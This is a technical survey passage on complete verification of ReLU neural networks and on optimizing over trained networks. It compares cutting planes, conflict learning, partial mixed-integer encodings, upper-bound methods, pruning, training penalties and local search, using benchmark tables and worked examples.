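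| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix-4 | 51.0 | 54.5 | 55.0 | 54.0 | 56.0 | 57.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 47.5 | 49.0 | 52.0 | 52.5 | 54.5 | 65.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv-4 | 56.0 | 58.5 | 60.0 | 60.5 | 62.0 | 63.5 |
| oval22 (30 instances) | 66.7 | 83.3 | 73.3 | 70.0 | 86.7 | 90.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5 | 59.5 | 62.5 | 61.5 | 62.5 | 84.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 67.5 | 67.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 78.5 |

BICCOS's own cuts helped on every benchmark. They did better than CPLEX's cuts on the largest networks but much worse on oval22, whose networks are small enough for CPLEX. There, CPLEX supplied about 5,600 cuts per hard instance, while BICCOS found about 150. The two kinds work well together. The automatic version had the best result on seven of the ten benchmarks, tied for the best on two, and fell behind only on the digit classifier.

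The multi-tree search contributed little. Adding it raised the result on two benchmarks, by one image each, and lowered it on four. Zhou and colleagues credit it with a significant boost and cite the 54.5% result on CNN-B-Adv, but that figure comes from the automatic version, which can also use CPLEX's cuts. The ablation does not separate the effect of shortening the cuts from the effect of exploring shallow branches first.

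On the large networks, BICCOS verified only a few more instances than β-CROWN. It verified 125 of 200 on CIFAR-100, up from 119, and 140 of 200 on Tiny ImageNet, up from 135. Clipping alone gave nearly the same totals, and the two methods together verified more than either alone, so each solves some instances that the other does not.

To test the cuts without the GPU, Zhou and colleagues also gave them to a mixed-integer solver. With these cuts, the solver was faster on all four benchmarks than Venus2, a verifier that uses a mixed-integer solver with its own cuts based on dependencies between neurons.

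### Conflict learning

SAT solvers, which look for true/false assignments that satisfy a formula, have long used a similar idea called conflict-driven clause learning. When a partial assignment fails, the solver records a clause that rules out the combination of decisions responsible. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) applied this to verification in a tool called NeuralSAT. A SAT-style search chooses neuron states, and a second solver uses bound propagation and linear programming to check whether a counterexample could exist with those states.

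Their example is a network with two neurons,

- a1 = ReLU(−0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1)
- a2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

and output a2 − a1 − 1, with x1 between −1 and 1 and x2 between −2 and 2. The task is to prove that the output is never positive. NeuralSAT first tries turning the second neuron off. The output is then at most −1, so it learns the clause "the second neuron is on". This forces the first neuron's pre-activation to be at least 0.5, so that neuron is on as well. The solver finds no counterexample with both neurons on, which completes the proof.

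A clause and a BICCOS cut can express the same fact. For example, the clause "the first neuron is off or the second is on" can be written as the cut z1 − z2 ≤ 0. But a SAT solver can use a clause to force a neuron's state only after it has fixed all the other neurons in the clause. A cut also limits fractional values of z, so it can improve the bound before the search has split any of the neurons in the cut. Zhou and colleagues give this as a main advantage of cuts.

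NeuralSAT also restarts its search periodically, discarding its decisions but keeping the clauses. The new tree can split neurons in a different order, which makes old clauses useful again. Duong and colleagues report that clause learning and restarts together increased the number of problems verified by 53% on one hard benchmark. NeuralSAT came second to α,β-CROWN in their tests on competition benchmarks, but Ladner and colleagues note that it runs on a wide range of benchmarks without tuning.

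*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) finds short clauses by analyzing proofs. When a linear program has no solution, some weighted sum of its equations contradicts the variables' bounds. PICID traces each bound in that contradiction back to the problem itself or to a split, and puts only those splits in the clause. This avoids the trial and error in BICCOS, but the clause depends on which proof the solver finds. In the two-neuron example with z1 = 1 and z2 = 0, a proof needs the first split if it uses a1 ≤ y1, but not if it uses a1 ≤ 2 instead.

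These clauses can often be shortened further. Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, try each unstable neuron in both states before the search and record which other neurons this forces on or off. They use these implications to remove redundant neurons from clauses and cuts. Shortening succeeded in at least 93% of attempts on PICID's clauses and in 16% to 47% of attempts on BICCOS's cuts.

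Together, all of their techniques reduced Marabou's timeouts on ACAS Xu from 40 to 15 out of 163. The gains over BICCOS were smaller, with one to four more instances verified on each of four benchmarks. On CNN-B-Adv, the average number of branches fell from 9,096 to 2,652, but the average time fell only from 17.9 to 16.1 seconds.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses clauses from a finished proof when solving related problems. For example, if a new problem involves the same property on a smaller input box, every combination the verifier has already ruled out remains impossible.

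### When cuts do not pay off

Cuts don't help on easy instances, and they take time to prepare. The multi-tree search adds about 2 to 10 seconds, and shortening the cuts adds 3 to 20 seconds in total on hard instances. If the time limit is short, the solver may reach it before the cuts have saved as much time as they took to prepare.

Cuts also do little to find counterexamples. In Davis and Wu's tests on SafeNLP, a set of language-processing networks, Marabou proved 24 more instances safe with their techniques but found 21 fewer counterexamples. They attribute the loss to the search visiting branches in a different order.

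For networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu, α,β-CROWN usually splits the input box instead of neurons. A proven box does not correspond to a combination of neuron states, so BICCOS cannot infer a cut from it.

Some problems produce only long cuts. Suppose we want to prove that the outputs of 20 side-by-side copies of the two-neuron network sum to more than 19.5. Each copy adds 0 to the lower bound before any splits, 1 if one of its neurons is fixed off, and 3 if both are. A branch therefore has to fix at least 14 neurons before the relaxation can prove the property. The resulting cut excludes at most one in 16,384 on/off patterns, and BICCOS cannot shorten it below 14 neurons without losing the proof. The convex hull inequalities for individual neurons prove the same property without branching.

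## Partial integer encodings and better upper bounds

Hybrid MILP (mixed-integer linear program), a verifier by Liao and colleagues, is a compromise between the exact mixed-integer program and its linear relaxation. It uses binary variables for a few selected neurons and the triangle relaxation for the others.

The partial program is a relaxation of the full one, so the result is a valid lower bound whichever neurons the verifier selects, although a poor selection makes the bound looser.

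Hybrid MILP proceeds as follows:

1. It runs α,β-CROWN for 10 seconds, or 30 on the larger networks. This settles the easy instances and finds the counterexamples.
2. For the remaining instances, it works forward through the layers. For each neuron, it solves one linear program with everything relaxed and uses the solution to score the unstable neurons in earlier layers.
3. It gives binary variables to the K neurons with the highest scores, and Gurobi solves the resulting program. The new bounds carry over to later layers.
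4. It treats the network's outputs in the same way and checks whether the lower bound on the margin is above zero.

Solving each program takes at most 2^K linear programs, however many unstable neurons the network has. The number of programs grows linearly with the number of neurons, and those for the same layer can be solved in parallel.

The method is incomplete. If the final lower bound is zero or less, the property may be false, or the relaxed neurons may have made the bound too loose. The solver's solution doesn't show which, because it may assign the relaxed neurons outputs that the real network never produces.

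### Scoring the neurons

Suppose the solver is minimizing f, and a neuron in the last hidden layer has weight −c in f, with c above zero. The linear program's solution gives this neuron a pre-activation y and an output a, which may be higher than ReLU(y). The neuron's solution-aware score is

c · (a − ReLU(y)).

Encoding this neuron exactly raises the bound by at most its score. If we lower a to ReLU(y) and change nothing else, the new point satisfies the exact encoding, and its objective is higher by exactly the score. The new minimum can't exceed this point's objective. A neuron with a positive weight scores zero, since its relaxation is already exact in a minimization.

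Liao and colleagues compare this with global scores, which they adapted from the splitting rules BaBSR and filtered smart branching. Global scores use only the weights and the neuron bounds, so they can't take into account where on the triangle the solution lies. In the two-neuron network, where f = 3 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), the linear program has many solutions with the same minimum of 0, and the solution-aware scores depend on which one the solver returns:

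| Solution | Scores, solution-aware | Scores, global |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x1 = 1, x2 = −1 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| x1 = 1, x2 = 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 and 1 |
| x1 = 1, x2 = 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

This example also shows a limit of both scores. Encoding either neuron alone leaves the bound at 0, but encoding both raises it to 1. A neuron with a score of zero doesn't help by itself, but it may still help in combination with others.

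For a neuron one layer further back, the method follows the correction to its output through the next layer. If a next-layer neuron lies on the slanted side of its triangle in the solution, the slope of that side scales the correction. If it lies on the ReLU, the correction passes through in full when the neuron is on and disappears when the neuron is well below zero. Global scores always use the slope. In one of the paper's examples, with two neurons in a row and both weights equal to −1, the global score is 1/4, while the real improvement can range from 0 to 1/2. The solution-aware score is never below the real improvement.

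On CNN-B-Adv, a photograph classifier with 16,634 ReLUs, 10 neurons chosen by the solution-aware score tightened the fourth layer's bounds as much as 22 chosen by a global score. An older rule from 2020, which multiplies a neuron's weight by the width of its bounds, needed 24 neurons to match the best 4. These figures come from one image, but the pattern was similar on others.

However, the solution-aware score works poorly for ordering branches. When Liao and colleagues made Gurobi branch on 60 selected neurons in order of this score, solving took 971 seconds, compared with 306 in Gurobi's own order and 281 in order of the global scores. The solution-aware score is based on one solution of the relaxation, and that solution changes after a few splits.

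### How many binary variables to use

The table gives the average bound width, u − l, at different values of K for the third hidden layer of a digit classifier with five layers of 100 neurons.

| Binary variables | Time (s) | Average width |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.6 | 1.76 |
| 10 | 22.5 | 1.37 |
| 21 | 47.6 | 1.13 |
| 24 | 70.8 | 1.08 |
| 29 | 373 | 1.00 |
| 116 (all) | 3,300 | 0.90 |

Hybrid MILP uses 21 to 24 binary variables for this layer, which gives about three quarters of the possible tightening in 1% to 2% of the time. It uses at least 48 for the second hidden layer, 11 for the fourth and 6 for the fifth, because the programs get larger with depth and Liao and colleagues wanted every layer to take about the same time. It uses at least 14 for the output.

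Using a partial integer program works better than stopping a full one early. For the seventh layer of a digit classifier, a partial program with six binary variables reached an average width of 2.80 in 21 seconds, while a full program took 407 seconds to reach the same width. The rolling horizon of Zhao and colleagues benefits from the same effect.

On CNN-B-Adv, the verifier starts with at least 45 binary variables for each output and adds more, up to 300, until the best solution Gurobi has found has a margin of about 0.1. This rule makes sense because the partial program's minimum can't be above the margin of any solution it allows. If one of those solutions has a negative margin, that selection of binary variables can't prove the property, however long the solver runs.

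### Networks not trained for verification

Liao and colleagues focus on networks that were not trained to be easy to verify. Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, call such networks verification-agnostic and give several reasons to care about them. Training for verifiability rules out other training methods that may make a network more robust in practice. Companies often can't easily change how they train a production model. Sometimes the specification also contains a network, such as an image generator that models realistic changes in lighting.

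Ordinary relaxations can fail badly on these networks. Dathathri and colleagues report that, for a digit classifier trained to resist attacks but not for verification, linear relaxations verified 1% of images, while their semidefinite method, SDP-FO, verified 88%.

Liao and colleagues also consider these networks the simplest source of problems on which branch and bound gets stuck. They argue that the yearly competition, with its typical time limit of 300 seconds, has led developers to optimize for instances that take tens of seconds. On the network with five layers of 100 neurons, other complete methods left many images undecided even with 10,000 seconds per image. Marabou verified 28% of images, a full mixed-integer program 40% and a verifier called NNenum 49%, while up to 90% might be robust based on the attacks that failed.

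The next table gives the percentage of 100 images that each verifier left undecided, with the average time per image in seconds.

| Network | α,β-CROWN, 30 s limit | α,β-CROWN, 2,000 s limit | Refined α,β-CROWN | Hybrid MILP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits 5×100 | 55% (19) | 50% (1,026) | 13% (92) | 13% (46) |
| Digits 5×200 | 47% (17) | 46% (930) | 9% (80) | 8% (71) |
| Digits 8×100 | 58% (20) | 58% (1,163) | 21% (102) | 15% (61) |
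| Digits 8×200 | 55% (18) | 54% (1,083) | 16% (83) | 8% (78) |
| Digits 6×500 | 51% (16) | 50% (1,002) | – | 10% (402) |
| CNN-B-Adv | 22% (9) | 20% (373) | – | 11% (417) |

(The refined version can't handle the last two networks.)

Raising α,β-CROWN's time limit from 30 to 2,000 seconds settled at most five more images per network, because 67 times as many branches may add only about six levels to the search tree. Hybrid MILP, which ran its integer programs on 20 CPU threads, settled 37 to 46 more images than α,β-CROWN on each digit classifier, usually in a tenth of the time or less.

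The advantage is much smaller on CNN-B-Adv and may come from the choice of baseline. Liao and colleagues had no access to CPLEX, so they could not run α,β-CROWN with that solver's cuts. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, the automatic version of BICCOS, which can use those cuts, left 10.5% of images on this network undecided. Hybrid MILP left almost the same share, 11%, although on a different set of images. Liao and colleagues' conclusion that hard instances have no alternative to partial integer programs is therefore too strong, at least for this network.

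Hybrid MILP also slows down close to the point where the property becomes false. For one image on the 6×500 network, attacks succeed once each pixel can change by about 0.11. Partial programs verified the image for changes of up to about 0.1, while α,β-CROWN reached only 0.0467 in 10,000 seconds. But each partial program took an average of 45 seconds, compared with 1.4 seconds at the usual limit of 0.035.

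### E-Globe and the upper bound

Hybrid MILP improves only the lower bound. E-Globe, by Li and colleagues, also improves the upper bound and searches until the two bounds are within a chosen tolerance ε of each other.

For the upper bound, E-Globe writes each unstable ReLU without a binary variable:

- y = p − q and a = p
- p ≥ 0 and q ≥ 0
- pq = 0.

The last line, a complementarity constraint, forces p or q to be zero. SART splits y the same way but uses a binary variable where it has to force one part to zero.

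Because this encoding is exact, every point that satisfies it is the network's response to an actual input, so its margin is an upper bound on the minimum. But E-Globe allows pq to be as large as 10^−8 to 10^−5 to help the solver, and Li and colleagues report that this changes the bound by less than 0.00001. Running the input through the network would remove that error.

The constraint pq = 0 makes the problem nonconvex, so E-Globe uses IPOPT, a solver that searches for a local minimum. In the two-neuron network, IPOPT may stop at its starting point if it starts at x1 = −1, x2 = 0. Both neurons are off there and stay off under any small change to the input, so f stays at 3. This is a valid upper bound on the minimum, which is 1, but it is also the largest value f takes.

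Li and colleagues prove that if no unstable neuron has both p and q at zero, and a standard technical condition holds, the solution is the best one for its on/off pattern. The bad start in the example meets the first condition, since q = 1 for both neurons. Another pattern may still contain a lower value, so the theorem can't explain by itself why the bounds are so close to the true minimum in practice.

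### How close the upper bounds are

Li and colleagues tested the bounds on a digit classifier with two layers of 50 neurons and a CIFAR-10 photograph classifier with two layers of 256. The table shows the average distance from the true minimum, over 10 digit images and 100 photographs. PGD is a standard gradient-descent attack.

| Network | Allowed change | E-Globe, upper bound | PGD, upper bound | α-CROWN, lower bound |
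| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits | 0.01 | 0.0004 | – | 0.47 |
| Digits | 0.1 | 0.43 | – | 35.5 |
| Photographs | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.17 | – |
| Photographs | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.20 | – |

E-Globe's bounds are very tight, but the comparison with PGD is weaker than it looks. The paper says that PGD gives no valid upper bound when it fails to find a counterexample, and credits it with bounds for only 21% of photographs at the smaller perturbation and 42% at the larger. But the margin at any allowed input is a valid upper bound, including the input where a failed attack ends. PGD also took only 0.002 seconds on average, so it could have restarted from hundreds of points in the time one IPOPT run took.

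The α-CROWN column is for a different task, since only a lower bound can prove a property. With a change of 0.1 on the digits, nearly all of the remaining gap comes from the lower bound, and only branch and bound can close it.

The same caution applies to the times. On the digits with a change of 0.1, IPOPT took 1.4 seconds on average and Gurobi took 161. On the photographs, IPOPT finished within about 30 seconds, while many of Gurobi's runs reached the limit of 2,500 seconds. Above about 120 binary variables, Gurobi was typically 100 times slower. But Gurobi was also proving that no lower value exists. A fairer test would measure how long Gurobi takes to find an equally good solution, which it may do long before it completes the proof.

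### Searching from both sides

E-Globe combines these upper bounds with lower bounds from β-CROWN in one branch-and-bound search. The search ends when either bound settles the property, when the gap between the bounds is at most ε, or when it reaches its iteration limit.

IPOPT is much slower than β-CROWN, so E-Globe calls it only once every few branches. A split changes the constraints on only a few neurons, so starting each call from the parent branch's solution made the calls two to five times faster.

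The upper bound can also close branches, as in a generic solver. With a tolerance ε, a branch can close as soon as its lower bound reaches the best upper bound minus ε.

The published pseudocode differs from this in two ways. It discards every branch whose lower bound is above zero, which is right for deciding whether the property holds but could discard the minimum if it is positive. It also updates the lower bound for the whole problem with the largest of the branches' lower bounds, although only the smallest is valid. For example, after the first split of the two-neuron network, the branches have lower bounds of 1 and 0, which proves only that f ≥ 0.

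To choose the next split, E-Globe starts from the filtered smart branching score and adds a bonus for agreeing with the on/off pattern of IPOPT's solution:

score + λ × (share of unstable neurons whose state matches the pattern).

If IPOPT's solution is close to the true minimum, the bonus leads the search toward the branch that contains that minimum. That branch usually limits the lower bound for the whole problem, so it is useful to split it early. On one photograph, the lower bound rose faster with the bonus than with standard filtered smart branching. The difference became clear after about 200 rounds of branching, and λ = 0.1 worked best.

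The evidence for the full search comes from this same photograph, on which Gurobi needed over 2,000 seconds. Li and colleagues report that E-Globe was two to three orders of magnitude faster, depending on the tolerance, which they varied from 0.01 to 1. A tolerance of 1 can be far too loose to decide a property whose margin is close to zero. Li and colleagues compare E-Globe with β-CROWN only by how quickly the lower bound rises, and give no total times for reaching a verdict. It is therefore unknown whether the better upper bounds would help α,β-CROWN on a standard benchmark.

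Li and colleagues classify E-Globe as formally incomplete. For example, if the search stops with a lower bound of −0.004 and an upper bound of 0.005, the minimum is known to within 0.01 but could still be negative or positive.

### The sign or the value

Deciding whether a property holds requires only the sign of the minimum, which can take far less work to find than the minimum itself. In the earlier example of k copies of the two-neuron network side by side, the relaxation gives F ≥ 0 before any split, where F is the sum of their outputs. Splitting the neurons of a single copy produces three leaves, each with a lower bound of at least 1, which proves F > 0. Raising the lower bound close to the true minimum of k takes at least 3^k leaves, or about 3.5 billion for 20 copies.

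The value is worth computing when the size of a violation matters. Electricity grid operators could use neural networks to set generator outputs quickly, but such a network may exceed a limit on some inputs. A verdict of "unsafe" doesn't show whether the excess is tiny and perhaps acceptable, or large and dangerous. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, point out that a certified bound on the worst violation limits how severe it can be. They also penalized such bounds during training and tested this method on grids with up to 793 connection points.

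The method in *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020) uses an exact mixed-integer solver to find both the largest violation and the pattern of electricity demand that causes it. If the solver stops early, the largest violation it has found is only a lower bound on the worst case. An operator who needs a guarantee must use the solver's proven upper bound.

A verifier can also approximate the largest violation with a series of yes-or-no checks. In *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023), α,β-CROWN decided the hardest case on a test grid in 18 seconds, with the generator limit set to 120%, while Gurobi did not finish in an hour. If the largest violation lies between 0 and 1, seven such checks with different limits would locate it to within 0.01. But the checks get harder as the limit approaches the true value, so this approach is most useful when a rough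 value is enough.

The exact margin is usually less useful for an image classifier, because doubling the weights and constants of the last layer doubles every margin without changing any classification. Exact values matter more for the bounds of unstable hidden neurons, because these bounds affect how tight the neurons' triangle relaxations are.

Some applications need a good input but no proof. *BaB-ND* (2024) uses branch and bound to plan actions with a neural network that predicts how a physical system will respond. Because it must return a concrete sequence of actions with a low objective value, it adds a search for good solutions to each round and stops CROWN's backward pass early to estimate bounds faster.

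## Trained networks inside larger optimization problems

Engineers and planners often train a neural network, called a surrogate model, to imitate a slow simulation and then optimize over the network. For example, *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* uses one in place of a simulated chemical plant that turns natural gas into a hydrogen-rich mixture. The network has 13 outputs and two inputs: the share of gas that bypasses the reactor and the ratio of gas to steam. The task is to maximize the hydrogen content while keeping nitrogen to at most 34% of the product.

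Tsay studied a problem with integer decisions as well. A company has to decide which of 50 or 75 sites to open before it knows its customers' demand, and a network predicts the range of costs of serving them. Problems of this kind have the form

minimize c·x + d·f(x),

where x is the plan and f(x) is the network's output. Linear constraints may apply to both, and some entries of x may have to be whole numbers. The big-M encoding of the network is the same as before.

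### How this differs from checking robustness

A robustness check covers a small box around one image, so most neurons stay on or stay off throughout the box. In the largest classifier that Tjeng and colleagues verified, less than 2% of the neurons were unstable for an average image, meaning that they could be on for some inputs in the box and off for others. A surrogate has to cover every plan under consideration, so more of its neurons can be unstable. In Tsay's tests on standard two-input functions, essentially all 125 neurons of an ordinary five-layer network were unstable, and Gurobi did not finish within 30 minutes.

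Planning also requires finding the best plan, not only the sign of the minimum, so the solver has to close the whole gap between the upper and lower bounds.

Finding any acceptable solution can also be harder. In verification, any input in the box is acceptable, but in the chemical plant an arbitrary input may exceed the nitrogen limit.

A proven optimum is optimal only for the surrogate. The real plant may perform worse than predicted, and optimization makes this more likely because it tends to select inputs where the network's prediction is too optimistic.

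### Separating the network from the plan

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Mixed-Integer Optimization with Neural Constraints via Dual Decomposition*, keep the network out of the mixed-integer program. Lagrangian decomposition splits a network between all its layers, but their method makes a single cut, between the network and the rest of the problem. The network gets its own copy u of the plan x, and the two copies have to agree. The method adds

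λ·(u − x) + (ρ/2)‖u − x‖²

to the objective, where λ is a vector of multipliers and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. It then repeats three steps:

1. With u fixed, a mixed-integer solver finds the best x. This problem doesn't contain the network.
2. With x fixed, a gradient method improves u, typically with 25 steps.
3. The multipliers change by ρ(u − x).

The method stops when the copies differ by less than 0.0001. The size of the mixed-integer step doesn't depend on the network, and the time for the rest of each round grows only linearly with the number of weights. The method also works for networks that have no convenient big-M encoding.

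The method has no global guarantee for ReLU networks. The convergence theorem assumes that the network's contribution to the objective is smooth and convex and that both subproblems are solved exactly. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not meet these assumptions. Even when the assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees only that the copies converge to the same plan, which may not be optimal.

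A one-variable problem shows how. Suppose we want to minimize (x − 0.6)², where x must be 0 or 1. The best choice is x = 1, with a value of 0.16. The function is smooth and convex, and ρ = 4 is large enough for the theorem. Starting from u = 0 and λ = 0, the first rounds are:

| Round | Step 1 cost of x = 0 | Step 1 cost of x = 1 | Chosen x | New u | New λ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
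| 2 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.067 | 1.07 |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.68 | 0 | 0.022 | 1.16 |

The copies converge to 0, where the value is 0.36.

The method doesn't produce a lower bound either. For fixed multipliers, the joint minimum over x and u would be a lower bound, as in Lagrangian decomposition. But the squared penalty links the two copies, x and u, and the method minimizes over one at a time, using gradient steps that can stop at a local minimum.

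In the main experiment, the solver adjusts measurements of undrinkable water samples, within a budget for each feature, to maximize the number that a network classifies as drinkable. The baseline is SCIP with a big-M encoding.

| Network | Samples | SCIP: time (s) | Drinkable | Decomposition: time (s) | Drinkable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 layers of 16 | 25 | 0.2 | 57% | 1.7 | 57% |
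| 2 layers of 16 | 400 | 3.2 | 57% | 12.6 | 56% |
| 6 layers of 128 | 25 | 36 | 80% | 4.1 | 80% |
| 6 layers of 128 | 200 | 447 | 80% | 12 | 80% |
| 6 layers of 128 | 400 | 617 | 82% | 24.5 | 80% |

SCIP was faster on the smallest network. In the last row, decomposition was 25 times faster, but its plan made about eight fewer samples drinkable. The headline speedup of 120 times is closer to that in a separate tree-planting test, where the time for a network with 24 layers of 128 neurons fell from 860 to 6.5 seconds.

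Decomposition took 114 seconds with 100 samples on the largest network, which had 64 layers of 512 neurons. SCIP ran out of time or memory on every network larger than 16 layers of 128 neurons, so there is no proven optimum to compare with for those networks. With a limit of 50 rounds, the copies agreed in 75% of runs with an ordinary fully connected network and in half of the runs with an LSTM, a type of network for sequences.

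### Pruning the network

Pruning changes the network rather than the exact solver. Weight pruning removes the smallest weights, and node pruning removes the neurons with the smallest incoming weights. Both methods prune in stages and retrain the network between stages. A third method, structured perspective regularization (SPR), adds a training penalty that pushes all of a neuron's weights toward zero together, so that node pruning does less damage.

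Removing a neuron also removes its binary variable. Removing a single weight helps in another way. With interval arithmetic, the width of a neuron's bounds is

u − l = Σ |w_i| × (width of input i),

so setting a weight to zero removes a term from the sum and can never widen the bounds. Retraining could widen them again, but in the experiments they still ended up tighter. In a network with 20 layers of 102 neurons, the average width was around 10^10 before pruning. SPR reduced it by up to ten orders of magnitude when 60% of the neurons were removed.

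The paper tests 780 networks, with up to about 200,000 parameters, that approximate a two-input function with several local minima. It uses Gurobi and the open-source solver HiGHS with a two-hour limit. Gurobi increasingly timed out on unpruned networks as they grew beyond about 50,000 parameters. The largest networks became solvable after SPR removed 60% of the neurons. Plain node pruning had to remove 80% of the neurons, and weight pruning 99% of the weights. Pruning made solving 10 to 10,000 times faster, with larger gains on larger networks.

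The loss of accuracy from pruning also depends on the network's size. Networks with 200,000 parameters had an average error of 0.3% to 0.4% before pruning and lost the least accuracy when pruned. For a deep, narrow network with 10,000 parameters, removing 99% of the weights raised the error by up to 70 percentage points. The chemical plant problem often reached the two-hour limit with the large unpruned networks. With sufficiently pruned ones, it took seconds or less to solve, and the errors were mostly below 1%.

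Gurobi's proof then applies only to the pruned network. One can run the original network on the resulting plan, as Pham and colleagues did in earlier work that the paper describes. This shows how well the plan does on the original network, but not whether another plan would do better. The average error on test data doesn't show that either, because the error at the one input the solver picks may be much larger.

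Pruning and retraining also take time. The paper finds that heavy pruning makes sense when the same surrogate is used in many optimization runs. For a single run, light pruning or none may be faster overall.

### Training for easier optimization

Tsay's method makes the network easier to optimize while it is being trained. Training for certified robustness also tends to leave fewer unstable neurons, but its aim is a good bound on a classifier's output. Tsay instead penalizes the quantities that slow down a mixed-integer solver:

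- the average width u − l of the neuron bounds
- the distance of each unstable neuron from stability, which is the smaller of −l and u
- the relaxation gap at a training input, meaning the real output minus the lowest output that the linear relaxation allows there.

The first two need one extra pass of interval arithmetic per training step. The third needs a linear program, which makes training roughly five to ten times slower, but the solver's multipliers already provide the gradient, except for the effect of changing the bounds. The width penalty approximates that missing part, so it works well with the third method.

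The largest networks in the paper have five layers of 50 neurons and approximate a five-input function. The table shows averages at the weakest penalty setting, with Gurobi limited to 1,800 seconds.

| Penalty | Unstable neurons (of 250) | Relaxation gap | Solving time (s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 249.9 | 1,956 | over 1,800 |
| Sum of absolute weights | 204.2 | 32.7 | 1,042 |
| Bound width | 94.2 | 1.1 | 3.8 |
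| Distance from stability | 107.7 | 1.9 | 25.6 |
| Relaxation gap | 250.0 | 0.0 | 20.5 |
| Width and gap together | 87.6 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

The gap penalty leaves every neuron unstable, so Gurobi may still have to branch on many of them. On one set of smaller networks, with five layers of 25 neurons each, Gurobi took 582 seconds with this penalty alone.

At its weakest setting, the combined penalty reduced the test error of five-layer networks on three two-input functions to 0.89 times that of ordinary training. At ten times the strength, the error was 3.75 times as large, and at a hundred times, it was 43 times as large. A fast solve therefore doesn't prove that the method worked. In the site problem, a strong penalty on absolute weights cut Gurobi's time to 0.03 seconds on some networks, but their prediction loss was ten times worse because their outputs had become almost constant.

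The bound-width penalty did much better on that problem. With 75 sites and five layers of 25 neurons, the average solving time fell from 1,395 seconds to under one second, and the prediction loss fell by about 6%. As with pruning, Gurobi's solution is proven optimal only for the new network.

### Searching without a proof

Local search leaves the network unchanged but gives no proof of optimality. Tong, Cai and Serra (2024), in *Optimization Over Trained Neural Networks*, use the fact that the network is linear wherever no neuron changes state. Their method, Relax-and-Walk, finds the best input in the current linear region with a linear program. It then takes a small step further in the same direction and solves another linear program in the next region. When there is no improvement, it restarts from another point. The starting points come from the linear relaxation, with randomly chosen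 neurons forced on or off.

The two-neuron network shows the appeal and the limit of this approach. Every solution of its relaxation happens to be an optimum of the real network. Relax-and-Walk would therefore start at an optimum but couldn't prove it, because the relaxation gives only the lower bound f ≥ 0. If the walk started instead at x1 = −1 and x2 = 0, where IPOPT can also get stuck, it would stop immediately at f = 3.

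Tong, Cai and Serra compared Relax-and-Walk with Gurobi 10.0.1 on networks with random weights, allowing an hour for each. The largest network had 1,000 inputs and three layers of 500 neurons. Relax-and-Walk found a solution at least 1% better in 55% of cases, and Gurobi did so in 12%. Gurobi found no solution on the wide, deep networks. This result makes Gurobi look worse than necessary, because running the network on any allowed input gives a solution that Gurobi could have started from.

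In the other test, both methods searched for the most damaging small change to each of 50 digit images, for a trained classifier with two layers of 500 neurons. Relax-and-Walk did better on 68% of the images and Gurobi on 30%. On 10% of the images, only Relax-and-Walk found a change that fooled the classifier.

Linear programs also become too slow as networks grow. On the largest random networks, Relax-and-Walk averaged only three local searches in an hour. *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks* (Tong, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the linear programs with gradient steps, each of which takes little more than a forward and a backward pass. When progress stalls, the search restarts from a random perturbation of the best input so far. In deep networks the gradient can become tiny, so a second version estimates the distance to the next linear region and lengthens the step when necessary.

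The test networks had up to 1,000 inputs and eight layers of 10,000 neurons, or about 710 million weights. Each run took two hours on one processor core. The baseline, the earlier linear programming walk, still did best on the narrowest, shallowest networks. The gradient methods did better as the networks grew, and the version with adaptive steps was strongest on deep ones.

These results give little information about the distance to the true optimum, because the comparison was only with the best solution that any of the local searches found. All the networks had untrained, random weights, and the inputs only had to stay within a box. Tuning the gradient methods for each network shape meant trying 45 settings for five minutes on each of five networks, which takes almost 19 hours if run one after another.

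### DCEmbed

Gradient steps don't handle integer decisions directly. *DCEmbed* (Sreekumar, Vitercik and colleagues, 2026) keeps the integer decisions and other constraints exact and approximates only the network. It writes the network's output as a difference of two convex functions, f = G − H. In each round, it replaces H with a linear function that touches H at the current plan. This linear function never lies above H, so G minus the linear function is a convex upper bound on f. Minimizing that bound gives the next plan.

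To use G in an optimization problem, DCEmbed gives each neuron one continuous variable and two constraints, a ≥ y and a ≥ 0, which are the two lower sides of the triangle relaxation. These constraints are exact if raising a neuron's value can never lower the objective, as in the input-convex networks that Liu and colleagues studied. An ordinary network doesn't have this property, so DCEmbed adds terms to G to create it and subtracts the same terms through H.

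For example, take a network with two neurons in a row:

- a1 = ReLU(x)
- a2 = ReLU(1 − a1)
- f = a2

with x between −1 and 2. If we minimized a2 using only the two lower constraints, the solver could raise a1 to 1 even at x = −1, and would wrongly report f = 0 there. DCEmbed uses G = a2 + a1 and H = a1. Raising a1 by some amount lowers a2 by at most the same amount, so the solver gains nothing from a false value, and G comes out as max(1, a1), which is correct.

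The method can still get stuck. At x = 0.5, H has slope 1, so the next problem is to minimize max(1, a1) − x. Its minimum is 0, reached at any x from 1 to 2, and 0 is also the true minimum of f. But at x = −1, H has slope 0, so the next problem is to minimize max(1, a1). The point x = −1 already does so, and the search can stop there with f = 1.

The same upper estimate works for constraints on the network's output, because a plan that keeps the estimate below a limit also keeps the real output below it. But this constraint is stricter than necessary and may exclude good plans, so DCEmbed penalizes violations of it rather than forbidding them.

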